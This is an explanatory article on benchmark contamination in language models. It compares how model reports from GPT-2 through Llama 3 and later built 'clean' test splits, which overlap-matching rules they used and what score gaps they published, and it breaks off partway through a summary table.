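# Clean versus full benchmark splits: why removing overlapping items has changed language model scores so little

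## What a clean split is and why model reports contain one

A clean split is the part of a test that remains after a language model's developers remove every question whose text also occurs in the model's training data. They score the model on this part and compare the result with its score on the whole test. If the two scores are close, they usually conclude that leaked questions did little to inflate the published score. The practice spread after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. Most reports that have made the comparison since have found a difference of a few points or less. Only some of the possible explanations for this small difference are reassuring.

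### How test questions get into training data

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which developers run text through the network and repeatedly adjust it to improve its predictions. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on about 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. Shorter stages follow, including post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

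Much of the text comes from web archives such as Common Crawl, which copies web pages every month. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues filtered about 45 terabytes of compressed text from the 2016 to 2019 copies down to 570 gigabytes, which is still too much for anyone to read through before training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and developers compare models by the share each gets right. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and HumanEval consists of 164 small programming problems. The score is meant to show how well a model would do on new items of the same kind, which it can do only if the model has not trained on the test items. Researchers used to keep training and test data apart without much trouble. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language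 Models* that web-scale training data has made this very difficult, especially when a benchmark's makers drew on the same websites. Researchers usually call it contamination when the training data contain test items or text that gives away their answers.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search index over about 46 terabytes of text, lists four ways test items reach the web. Some benchmarks came from the web, like the problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. People build new benchmarks and online quizzes out of old ones. Blogs and papers print items as examples. Sometimes an item coincides with text that was already online. *K2-Horizon* adds two routes into training data that bypass the open web: synthetic data generated from benchmark problems, and public training datasets that include test questions.

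The share of a test that gets into training data varies widely between tests. In DCLM-baseline, a large corpus of filtered web text, the index found most of the wording of 27.7% of sampled MMLU questions and 40.1% of sampled passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The figure was 0.2% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and zero for HumanEval. Of the items found in that corpus, 82.6% appeared with their correct answers in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. Newer tests leak over time. None of the thirty AIME 2024 problems turned up in the older corpora, but three did in a crawl from January 2025.

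Suppose a test has 100 problems, ten of which leaked, and a model can solve 60% of problems of that kind without having seen them. If the model reproduces all ten leaked answers from memory, its score rises from 60% to 64%, because it would have solved six of those ten anyway. On the clean split, which leaves out the leaked problems, it solves 54 of the other 90, or 60%. The gap is the score on the full benchmark minus the score on the clean split, here four percentage points, and a positive gap suggests inflation.

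Models sometimes recite nearly whole tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. When the researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a HumanEval problem and let it continue past its answer, it wrote out the next problems in the test with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" from the original. Across all such prompts, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. The researchers then recomputed the scores with every recited item marked wrong, and the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This adjusted figure, which they call the Anti-Hack score, differs from a clean-split score because it counts leaked items as wrong instead of removing them, so a model loses credit even for problems it could have solved unaided. In the example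 of the 100 problems, the Anti-Hack score would be 54, six points below the model's real ability.

### Deleting training text and dividing the test

Developers look for contamination by searching for overlap, which is text that a test item and the training data share. Overlap is not conclusive evidence, because a shared sentence may give away an answer or may just be a stock phrase. Developers can use the overlap they find in two different ways, both called decontamination.

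One way to handle overlap is to delete the matching text before training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes doing this with post-training data. Plain string matching misses paraphrases and translations, so NVIDIA compared every training sample with the questions of 30 benchmarks using two measures of similarity, then had a language model judge each candidate match. It deleted 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which together matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

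The other option is to train the model on the data as they are and divide the test afterwards. A matching rule sorts the test items into flagged items, which overlap with the training data, and the clean split, which holds the rest. Apart from the search for overlaps, this takes almost no extra work, because the developers already have the model's answers and only need to recompute the average score on the clean items.

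Deleting overlapping text from the training data prevents inflated scores if it works, but researchers can't tell how much inflation it prevented unless they train a second model on the undeleted text. Dividing the test into flagged and clean items does produce a number, though it is less clear what that number means. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this post-hoc analysis and contrast it with causal analysis, in which researchers train on contaminated data and measure how far the score rises. The post-hoc number is a correlation, because the flagged items were not picked at random and may differ from the clean ones in more than whether they appeared in the training data. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, notes that they may differ in difficulty, format and popularity, and adds that a model can train on an item without any change in how it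 answers. Finding overlap therefore shows very little about its effect on the score until researchers compare scores.

### The bug in GPT-3's filter

OpenAI's researchers had not planned to rely on a divided test. Both methods had some precedent. One of the first papers to train a language model on Common Crawl reported finding and deleting a training document that overlapped with one of its tests. The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, checked for overlap after training. Their model did moderately better on the overlapping items, but these were often only a few percent of a test, too few to change the reported results much.

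For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for passages that also appeared in the benchmarks they planned to use, and deleted them. At first they removed any document with even one match, but this was too harsh on long documents. A whole book could be removed because a Wikipedia article in a test quoted one line of it. So they instead cut out the matching passage and the text around it, and discarded a document only if the cuts left it in more than ten pieces.

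A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, so some of the overlap that the search had detected stayed in the training data. The researchers discovered this in a later overlap analysis, after they had trained the model. Training had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, or ten years on a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. They judged a second run too expensive and set out to measure the effect of the remaining overlap instead.

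The GPT-3 researchers flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training data, usually 13 words but as few as eight for some tests. They chose to flag too much rather than too little so that they could trust that the remaining items were clean. They reasoned that if the model scores about as well on this clean split as on the full benchmark, contamination has probably not affected the result much, even if it is present. If the model scores lower on the clean split, contamination may be inflating the result. On most benchmarks the score hardly changed, although a quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged. The researchers concluded that either the filter had flagged far too many items or contamination has little effect on performance.

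Under either conclusion, the headline scores remain valid. Brown and colleagues also raised the possibility that the clean items happen to be easier than the flagged ones, by just enough to cancel the benefit of memorization. They thought this unlikely because so many benchmarks showed a shift near zero and because small models, which can memorize little, showed similar shifts. That is a reasonable argument against a coincidence, but it doesn't address leaked items that the filter missed, which remain in the clean split and raise both scores.

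The method also needs a clean split. Several language-modeling tests built on Wikipedia, along with the Children's Book Test, were almost entirely in the training data, so the researchers left them out of the paper.

Other developers later made the same comparison for models whose training had gone as planned. Many later reports, including those on Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models, divide benchmarks the way GPT-3's did, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025). More recently, *IronLLM* (2026) reports differences within 2.5 points on most benchmarks and describes them as a sign of limited impact. *HRM-Text* (2026) gives a score of 81.1 on the clean items of DROP, a reading-comprehension test, against 82.3 overall.

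### What K2-Horizon deleted

Deletion of overlapping training data has become more thorough. For *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, the K2 Team scanned all its training data against 208 benchmarks. Its program finds any run of eight tokens shared with a test item, extends the match as far as possible, and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare wording. If a document scored 0.85 or higher, the team deleted all of it, whereas GPT-3's developers cut out only a passage. The K2 Team deleted documents only for overlap with the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results.

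Very few documents matched a test item. The worst-affected dataset, a collection of reasoning examples, had matches in 0.026% of its documents, and 35 of the 37 datasets with any match had them in 0.01% or fewer. The team lists 88,625 deleted documents, with two collections still to be finished, and 197,149 matches, each pairing one document with one test item. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, account for about 85% of the matches. Four of the benchmark entries had none, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

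These percentages are shares of the corpus, so an entire test could have leaked even at a rate of 0.01%. A benchmark is so small beside a corpus that all of it could fit into a handful of documents. The 5,218 matches with GSM8K, for example, came from just 966 documents, an average of more than five test items per document.

Most of the deleted text was also the easiest kind to find, since about 172,000 of the matches were near-exact copies. The team says its scan will not find paraphrased or translated test items. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic models that start from the K2-Horizon models, gives the same warning about its own scan. Text that matched only benchmarks outside the 18 stayed in the training data. Anyone who tests the models on one of those benchmarks is therefore in roughly the same position as GPT-3's developers in 2020, who had overlap in their data and no prospect of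 retraining, but they can still split the test into clean and overlapping items.

### Two readings of a small gap

A one-point gap between a model's scores on the clean and full splits could mean that contamination had little effect, or that the comparison cannot detect the effect it had.

Under some possible explanations, the small gap correctly reflects that contamination barely affected the score. The rule may have flagged harmless text, such as a reading passage without its questions, so there was little contamination to begin with. The model may have trained on leaked items and then forgotten them. Bordt and colleagues observed this in small models, where after enough further training on fresh text, even 144 repetitions of a test question had no detectable effect on the scores. Or the leak may not have helped because the model fails nearly every item on the test, or passes nearly every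 item, with or without it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes an example of each.

The gap may also be small even though leaked items do inflate scores. The flagged items may be so few that even a large benefit on them barely moves the average. They may be harder than the clean items, which would offset the benefit. The rule may have missed plain copies, leaving leaked items in the clean split, and Singh and colleagues think this is the likely reason why many prominent model reports underestimated the effect. The clean split may also contain items that appear in the training data in reworded form. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that none of the standard methods they tried caught more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates they had found. Finally,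 training on some of a benchmark's items may improve a model's answers to the others, which would raise the clean score too, even if the rule flagged every leaked item correctly.

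## Deciding which test items count as overlapping

Developers need a rule for how much text a test item must share with the training data to be flagged and left out of the clean split. Most published rules are based on runs of identical text. Developers usually normalize the text first, removing trivial differences such as capital letters and punctuation. They then break the test item into runs of characters or into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and search the training data for each run. Some rules flag an item if any run matches, while others flag it only if the share of the item that matches reaches a threshold.

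The rules differ enough that a single question can be clean in one report and flagged in another. Here is an invented one:

> A baker carried her trays to the village market and quickly sold 36 rolls for two dollars each before the rain started. How much money did she make in total?

The question has 30 words, and we can assume that each is one token. Suppose the training data contain a worksheet that opens with the same first sentence, but with 48 rolls instead of 36, and then continues differently. An unrelated page contains the sentence "How much money did she make in total?" The question shares three runs of text with the training data: its first 12 words, the nine words from "rolls" to "started", and the eight words of the last sentence. Only the number 36 has no match. It is debatable whether this is contamination, because the worksheet contains the story but not the number 36 or the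 answer.

### Rules that need only one match

GPT-3's developers flagged a test item if it shared even one run of N words with the training data, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. They set N separately for each test at the 5th percentile of its item lengths, so about 95% of the items had at least N words. On ordinary tests they kept N at 8 or above, because shorter runs matched by coincidence too often, and they capped it at 13 to save computation. N was 8 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 10 for the trivia test TriviaQA and 13 for DROP. For artificial tasks such as anagrams, they let N go as low as 2.

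The baker question would probably belong to a test with an N of 13, because few mathematics word problems are shorter than 13 words. Its longest matching run has 12 words, so it would stay in the clean split. In a test with many short items, N might be 8, and any of its three matching runs would be enough to flag it, including the stock sentence at the end. Whether a question is flagged therefore depends on the length of the other questions in the test. The developers searched all of their filtered web text but trained on only 40% of the Common Crawl documents in it, so some flagged items may match documents that the model never saw.

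For its next model, OpenAI switched to matching characters. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the researchers removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each test item, and flagged the item if any appeared in the training data. If an item had fewer than 50 characters, they searched for the whole item. For most of the academic benchmarks, they estimated the flagged share from 1,000 randomly chosen items.

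This takes little computation, but the result depends partly on luck. The baker question has 126 letters and digits, and so 77 possible stretches of 50. Only four of them, all within the first 12 words, appear in the worksheet. The chance that at least one of three random picks is among these four is 1 − (73/77)³, or about 15%. Even if some page contained the entire question with only the number changed, 26 of the 77 stretches would match, and the rule would still miss the copy about 29% of the time. The report warns that a small difference between the two texts can hide a match.

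### Rules that score how much of an item matches

A single match does not show whether the training data contain the whole item or only one sentence of it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of Llama models, raises this objection to the earlier rules. It adds that in some tests, such as BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, only the passages come word for word from the web, so even a long match may be harmless.

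Google's developers had already switched to a score for PaLM. According to *Llama 2*, they flagged an item if 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. Singh and colleagues use a version of this rule that first converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation. The baker question has 30 words and therefore 23 8-grams. Eight of these appear in the training data: five in the run of 12 words, two in the run of nine, and one in the last sentence. That is 35%, below the 70% threshold, so the question stays in the clean split.

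Changing one word can substantially lower the share of 8-grams that match under this rule, because it affects every 8-gram that contains the word. If a page contained the entire baker question with 48 in place of 36, eight of the question's 23 8-grams would no longer match. The remaining 15 make up 65%, so PaLM's rule would not flag this nearly perfect copy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a rule that also searches for 8-grams but scores an item by the share of its tokens that lie inside any 8-gram found in the pretraining data. The baker question scores 97% (29 of 30 tokens), although the same matches gave 35% under PaLM's rule. The score is higher because an isolated run of eight matching words contains only one 8-gram, but all eight words count as matched.

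For Llama 3, Meta chose each benchmark's threshold after computing the results, using the value that produced the largest statistically significant gap across three model sizes. A small gap at that threshold is more informative than one at an arbitrary threshold, but a large gap is less informative because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large.

For Llama 2, Meta tried to allow for small edits. It converted the test items to tokens, in the format the model would receive, and searched the training data for them. A token counted as contaminated if it was in a matching run of at least ten tokens. The two texts could differ in up to four positions within a run, but not in its first ten tokens or at its end. Meta used an index that allows fast lookup of any string, and found all such matches in about seven hours on roughly 1,500 processor cores.

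In the baker question, the match runs from the first word to "started", skipping the changed number. It is 22 tokens long, which is 73% of the question, or 70% if the changed number is not counted. The eight words of the last sentence are too few to count. If no differences were allowed, the nine words after the number would also be too few, and the score would be 40%.

*Llama 2* divides the items by this score at 20% and 80% rather than using a single flag, and later papers use the same cutoffs for quite different measurements. *Infini-gram mini*, for example, takes a 50-character stretch starting at each word and calculates the share of these stretches that occur in the corpus. It calls an item clean below 20%, dirty from 80% and suspicious in between. With spaces and punctuation left in, the baker question has 21 such stretches, four of which match. The share is 19%, so the question narrowly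 counts as clean.

### Counting only the longest run

All the scores so far can combine matches from different documents. Singh and colleagues propose a rule they call longest-match, which counts only the longest single run of matching tokens. Their program finds a match of eight tokens, extends it in both directions as long as the texts agree, and divides the longest match's length by the item's length. The program can allow for differing tokens, as Llama 2's rule does, but their preferred setting allows none. The baker question then scores 12 out of 30, or 40%.

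They too chose thresholds by looking at the scores. For the first generation of Llama models, their thresholds for this rule ranged from 5% to 23%, depending on the test and the model, far below PaLM's 70%. The baker question's overlap exceeds all of them. A stock sentence can still be enough to make a short question count as overlapping, since a single eight-token match in a 30-token question gives an overlap of 27%.

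| Rule | What counts as a match | Threshold | Result for the baker question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | N words, with N from 8 to 13 | One match | Clean if N is 13, flagged if N is 12 or less |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters, three random picks | One match | Flagged about 15% of the time |
| PaLM | 8-grams | 70% of 8-grams | 35%, clean |
| Llama 2 | 10 or more tokens, up to four differences | Cuts at 20% and 80% of tokens | About 73%, between the cuts |
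| Llama 3 | 8 tokens | Share of tokens, set for each test | 97%, flagged at almost any threshold |
| *Infini-gram mini* | 50 characters, starting at each word | Cuts at 20% and 80% of stretches | 19%, clean |
| Longest-match | Longest run of 8 or more tokens | Share of tokens, set for each test and model | 40%, flagged at the thresholds above |

Later summaries of these rules are not always reliable. Singh and colleagues give PaLM's match length as 8 in their text but 13 in a table. In one place they also describe GPT-3's rule as a share of tokens, although GPT-3's developers flagged any item with at least one match.

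### What each choice costs

Counting only long runs of matching words as overlap can miss edited copies. If the minimum is 13 words, one change in every dozen words is enough to hide a copied text completely. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still used 13-grams to compare 13,565 training tasks for command-line AI agents with the tasks of two benchmarks, and found no sign of overlap. Because a language model wrote the training tasks, any benchmark task it reproduced could easily have been slightly reworded, so the absence of 13-word matches is fairly weak evidence.

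Searching for shorter runs of matching text finds more copies but also more stock phrases. In the training data of the first Llama models, Singh and colleagues found matches for 33.8% of PIQA items when they required ten tokens, and for 67.9% when they required eight. In other tests, phrases such as "is to the left of the red ball" and "to make every square inch of the" caused unhelpful matches. GPT-3's developers had already met this problem when they deleted overlapping text before training. They ignored any 13-word run found in more than ten documents, because most such runs were common expressions or legal boilerplate.

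Some short matches are hard to classify even by eye. One GSM8K question asks about the wheels on 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles, and its longest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles". Singh and colleagues think this was probably a real leak, partly because the two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. But larger models solve more problems anyway, so they might have solved this one without a leak.

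Allowing for differences inside a match has little effect on how items rank by contamination. When Singh and colleagues allowed five differing tokens instead of none, some items' contamination scores rose by as much as 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the rank correlation between the two orderings was at least 0.978 on every test. One likely reason is that the allowance covers only substituted tokens. If the worksheet had said "48 fresh rolls", the extra word would have shifted the rest of the sentence out of alignment, and Llama 2's match would have ended at "sold".

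A rule that pools matches from many documents can also flag an item that no single document contains. Suppose the three matching runs in the baker question came from three unrelated web pages. The results under the rules for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3 would not change, since these rules check only whether each run exists somewhere. Llama 3's score would still be 97%, although no page contained more than 12 words of the question. Llama 2's score would fall from 73% to 40%, because its 22-token match existed only in the worksheet.

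Llama 2's rule can also pool separate matches if each is long enough, so Meta repeated its analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens and reported the largest minimum at which a test still seemed to be affected. If the worksheet were in the training data, the baker question would still score about 73% at a minimum of 20 tokens but zero at 30. Longest-match avoids pooling, but it gives an item with one matching sentence the same score as an item with that sentence and several shorter matches.

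Developers must also choose which part of an item to search for. OpenAI searched for GPT-4's test questions or passages without their answers, and sometimes without the multiple-choice options. Its report says these omissions may have produced more false positives. *Infini-gram mini* likewise uses only the question, or only the passage when a test supplies one. Singh and colleagues attach the correct option to multiple-choice questions before searching. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates items whose input alone appears online from items whose input and answer both do. This comes closer to identifying a leak, since a question without its answer gives a model much less to memorize.

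### Llama 2's four groups

*Llama 2* then uses the items' scores in a statistical test for inflation. Because clean items may differ from the rest in other ways, Meta's researchers did not want to rely on one comparison. They reasoned that if contamination raises benchmark scores, the model should do worse than average on the cleanest items and better than average on the most contaminated ones. They called an item "clean" if less than 20% of its tokens were in matches and "not clean" otherwise. They also called it "dirty" if 80% or more were in matches and "not dirty" otherwise. These groups overlap, so the baker question, at 73%, is both "not clean" and "not dirty".

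For each group they calculated how unusual its score was:

Z = (score of the group − expected score) / σ

The expected score is the average score of random groups of the same size, which is practically the score on the full benchmark. σ is how much the scores of such groups typically vary. For a test with right and wrong answers, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers on the full benchmark and n is the number of items in the group. The researchers concluded that contamination had affected a test only if the absolute value of Z exceeded 2 for all four groups.

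*HRM-Text*, published in May 2026, uses the same groups and the same test, but requires exact matches of 13 or 20 tokens. The baker question, with no run longer than 12, would score zero and count as clean, so the same labels do not guarantee the same groups. The larger of two models that the paper tested showed an effect on DROP with 13-token matches:

| Group | Share of tokens in matches | Items | Score | Z |
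|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| Not clean | 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Not dirty | Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| Dirty | 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

When matches had to be at least 20 tokens long, the test found no significant effect. A longer minimum moves items with only shorter matches into the clean group. This makes the clean and overlapping groups harder to tell apart if those items were leaked, but gives a more accurate result if the shorter matches were coincidences. The test cannot show which is the case.

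The four conditions are also not fully independent. The clean and not-clean groups together make up the whole benchmark, so if one scores below average, the other must score above it. The larger group's Z equals the smaller group's Z, with the sign reversed, multiplied by the square root of (smaller size / larger size). For DROP, 3.23 multiplied by the square root of 3,632/5,904 gives 2.53. The dirty and not-dirty groups are related in the same way. The test therefore amounts to two comparisons, and the significance of each depends on the larger group, whose Z is closer to zero.

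This makes it hard to detect contamination that affects only a few items. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, of which 50 are complete copies and the rest have no matches. Even if the model answers all 50 copies correctly, it has 550 correct answers among the other 950, or 57.9%. The typical variation for a group of 950 is about 1.6 points, so Z is only −1.3, which doesn't reach the threshold for an effect. A much larger benchmark with the same proportions would pass the threshold easily.

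A significant result also does not prove that the model memorized anything, because the groups may still differ in popularity or difficulty. If questions about famous texts share more wording with the web and are also easier for the model, all four conditions can hold even if the model has never seen any of the test questions.

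## The differences that model reports have published

Developers have compared clean and full scores for their own models since 2019. Most published gaps are three points or less, and many are negative, meaning that the model did slightly better on the clean split. Most of the notable exceptions came from a few benchmarks, especially PIQA, HellaSwag and DROP. Later developers adopted the method and often also found that removing overlapping items changed scores little.

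### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI searched the training data of GPT-2, released in 2019, for 8-grams from several tests. On average, 3.2% of the 8-grams in the language-modeling tests, which measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, also occurred in GPT-2's training data. The same tests shared 5.9% with their own official training sets, so GPT-2's web data contained less of the test text than researchers already tolerated.

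GPT-2's developers also estimated how much overlap affected the scores on a few tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9% when they left out every passage with any overlap. They said the drop was small because only about one passage in 200 had significant overlap. CoQA asks questions about passages, and the developers used a part of it that draws on five kinds of source. The training data contained about 15% of the news passages, and the model scored about three points higher on those. Across all five kinds, the developers estimated that overlap raised the score by 0.5 to 1 point. The training data could not have included CoQA's questions, because CoQA came out after the data's cutoff date.

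The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in a deliberately ambiguous sentence. Only ten of its 273 items shared an 8-gram with the training data, and one of those appeared there in a context that gave away the answer. The developers concluded that overlap slightly but consistently improved their results.

The GPT-3 results followed a year later and cover many more tests. Brown and colleagues give scores on the full set, the flagged items and the clean split for 42 tests, counting two versions of LAMBADA separately. The full and clean scores differ by one point or less on 28 of the tests, and by three points or less on 40.

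The differences are relative changes, calculated by dividing the change in score by the score on the full benchmark. Of the 42 differences, 35 are within 3%. The clean score was lower on 13 tests and higher on 11, and on the other 18 the change rounds to zero.

Relative changes can be misleading when scores are low. On an artificial task of recognizing words spelled backwards, GPT-3 got 0.4% right on the full test and 0.3% on the clean split. The relative drop is 26%, the largest in the table, although the gap is only 0.1 points.

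Brown and colleagues marked two results with an asterisk as possibly inflated. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 82.3% on the full benchmark and 79.3% on the clean split, with 29% of the items flagged. On Winograd, it scored 88.6% on the full benchmark and 86.2% on the clean split. The paper's text gives the flagged share of Winograd items as 45%, but its table lists 164 of 273, or 60%. The table is probably right, because only its counts fit the scores. The 164 flagged items at 90.2% and the 109 clean items at 86.2% average out to 88.6%.

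The two gaps are similar in size, but PIQA's is unlikely to be due to chance, while Winograd's easily could be. By the formula that Meta later used for Llama 2, the clean group's Z is about −2.8 for PIQA and −0.8 for Winograd. Winograd has so few items that its gap would have had to be more than six points for that Z to exceed 2 in magnitude. Even PIQA's gap could have a harmless cause, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged items were simply easier.

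The largest gaps come from two reading tests with few clean items. On DROP, the score fell from 36.5 on the full set to 29.5 on the clean items, but only 638 of 9,536 items (7%) were clean. On QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the score rose from 44.3 to 54.1, but only 38 of 7,353 items were clean. Both tests use F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

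With only 38 clean items, QuAC's clean average can be several points off by chance, so we can conclude very little from its gap. DROP has 638 clean items, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for its seven-point difference. The matching training documents contained only the passages, not the questions, so Brown and colleagues attributed that difference to the clean items being of a slightly different kind from the rest.

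Clean and full scores often barely differed, even when the search flagged a large share of a test. It flagged 43% of LAMBADA, and the developers thought much of this was real contamination, yet removing the flagged items lowered the score only from 86.4% to 86.0%. For German-to-English translation, where the search flagged a quarter of the items, the score fell more, from 43.0 to 40.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. Across all the tests, the developers saw no relation between the flagged share and the direction of the difference, though the differences varied more when few clean items remained.

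### Google's models, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Google researchers repeated the GPT-3 analysis for FLAN, a model trained to follow written instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports full and clean scores for 26 of the tests OpenAI had used for GPT-3. FLAN's pretraining data was almost five times as large as GPT-3's, and the researchers warned that this could produce more false positives.

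The gap was at most 1.1 points on 22 of the 26 tests. The search had flagged at least 97% of the items in the other four: DROP, SQuADv2 and two rounds of ANLI, a reasoning test of whether a statement follows from a passage. In the first ANLI round, 14 of 1,000 items were clean, and FLAN got eight of them right, for a clean score of 57.1%, nine points above the full score. In the second round, it got eight of 21 clean items right, which put the clean score almost five points below the full score, a gap that one more correct answer would have closed.

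Apart from these four tests, the researchers found only two on which the clean score was more than 1% lower in relative terms. These were PIQA and ReCoRD, the second of which asks a model to fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article. The gaps were only 0.4 and 0.1 points, but the researchers marked both results with an asterisk.

The scores behind these two gaps are also puzzling. FLAN's PIQA score is 23.7% in the overlap analysis but about 81% in the main results, and guessing would give 50%. Its ReCoRD score is 4.6% in the overlap analysis and about 68% in the main results. According to the paper, the scores differ slightly because the overlap analysis used a single wording of the instructions for each test. That can hardly explain a difference of 57 points, so the researchers probably scored these answers differently. If so, the tiny gaps may not apply to the main results.

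*GLaM* (2021), on another Google model, gives the number of flagged items in 28 tests but no clean scores, so the gap between clean and full scores is unknown. More than half of the items were flagged in 15 of the tests. The researchers used FLAN's method and wrote that their counts roughly matched those in earlier work, but the count for StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, clearly did not. They flagged all 1,871 of its items, whereas the FLAN researchers had flagged seven and the GPT-3 researchers two. A copy of the test could have entered the newer data, or the count could be a mistake.

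For several other models, Singh and colleagues compiled approximate figures from the developers' reports. They list ten tests for PaLM, with between 20% and 85% of the items flagged. The gaps ranged from −5.8 to 3.5 points for the largest PaLM model and from −0.6 to 4.4 for the smallest. For its successor, PaLM 2, the gaps on three summarization tests were between 0.3 and 0.6 points, although up to 47% of the items were flagged.

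The overview's entry for GPT-4 is less useful. It reports that 0.6% to 3.4% of items were flagged in four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 21% to 25% in HumanEval and DROP. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams written for people, but the overview gives no score difference for these. The only effect it lists for the model is "<0%", and it is unclear which tests this covers or whether a negative value means a higher or a lower clean score.

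*Llama 2* reports signs of inflation on HellaSwag, in which a model picks which of four sentences best continues a short description, and on the humanities subjects of MMLU. The gaps on these tests were between 2.1 and 2.8 points for the smallest Llama 2 model, according to Singh and colleagues' overview, and up to 3.1 points for the largest. The humanities questions also affected the largest model's overall MMLU score, but the gap there was only 0.9 points.

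Singh and colleagues enter zero, rather than a measured gap, for the tests on which Meta found no inflation, such as GSM8K and HumanEval. Meta's researchers left out the results for every test that failed their four-group criterion, so some of these tests may have had gaps that were too small or too noisy to meet it. A test as small as HumanEval would need a very large gap to meet the criterion.

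### Llama 3 and later reports

By 2024 some developers of open models were also publishing these comparisons. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of assembling training data, used Llama 2's cutoffs for a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model's scores on the full tests and on the clean items were similar for most tasks, including MMLU, even though its training data, DCLM-baseline, contained most of the wording of over a quarter of sampled MMLU questions.

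Meta's results for Llama 3, from the same year, look different. Meta estimated gaps for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Across the 15 tests with a published estimate, the largest model's gap was under three points on eight and between 3.9 and 41 points on the other seven. One reason for the difference is probably that Meta matched short runs of text and chose each test's threshold after seeing the results.

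The two largest gaps for the 405-billion-parameter model were on tests with almost no clean items. Meta flagged 95% of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and found gaps of 26 to 41 points, depending on the model. It flagged 98% of AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, and found gaps of 8.5 to 19.9 points. The remaining 5% and 2% of items may be unusual, as the GPT-3 researchers suspected for DROP.

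The gaps on HellaSwag and PIQA are harder to dismiss. Meta flagged 85% of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 items, which left about 1,500 clean, and the gap was 14.3 to 14.8 points for all three models. On PIQA, where Meta flagged 55% of the items, it was 7.9 to 8.5 points. Chance can't explain gaps this large on so many items, and choosing the best threshold would add far less than 14 points. But the flagged items could still be easier, and the near-identical gaps for small and large models don't rule that out.

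Other tests had a similar share of flagged items but no such gap. Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google's search engine. That share was almost as large as PIQA's, but the gap was between 0.8 and 1.6 points. On WorldSense, a reasoning test with 73% of its items flagged, the gap was −3.1 points for the smallest model and 3.9 for the largest.

Meta gave no estimate for six tests, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, which developers relied on heavily at the time. On these four, shared runs of eight tokens were so common that even strict thresholds left no usable comparison, and Meta suggested that other detection methods might be necessary. The size of the gap between clean and full scores is therefore unknown for Llama 3's knowledge and coding results.

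The most recent results are more like the older ones. *HRM-Text* applied Llama 2's test for inflation to two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks and at two match lengths, for a total of 32 checks. The only significant result was the larger model's 1.2-point gap on DROP with 13-token matches. That result is too strong to attribute to chance, even among 32 checks, because the Z-score for the most contaminated group was almost 5. *HRM-Text* concluded that exposure to test items was unlikely to be driving the models' scores.

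The table below gives ranges across tests. The figures for PaLM and GPT-4 come from Singh and colleagues' overview, which does not record what the developers concluded.

| Model | Year | Flagged share | Gap in points | Developers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 3.2% of 8-grams on average in language-modeling tests | 0.3 on LAMBADA, 0.5 to 1 on CoQA | Small but consistent benefit |
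| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% to 99% | −9.8 to 7.0, within 3 on 40 of 42 tests | Little effect on most tests, PIQA and Winograd doubtful |
| FLAN | 2021 | 0.2% to 99% | −10.6 to 4.8, within 1.1 on 22 of 26 tests | No general effect, PIQA and ReCoRD doubtful |
| GLaM | 2021 | 0.3% to 100% | None published | Overlap similar to earlier work |
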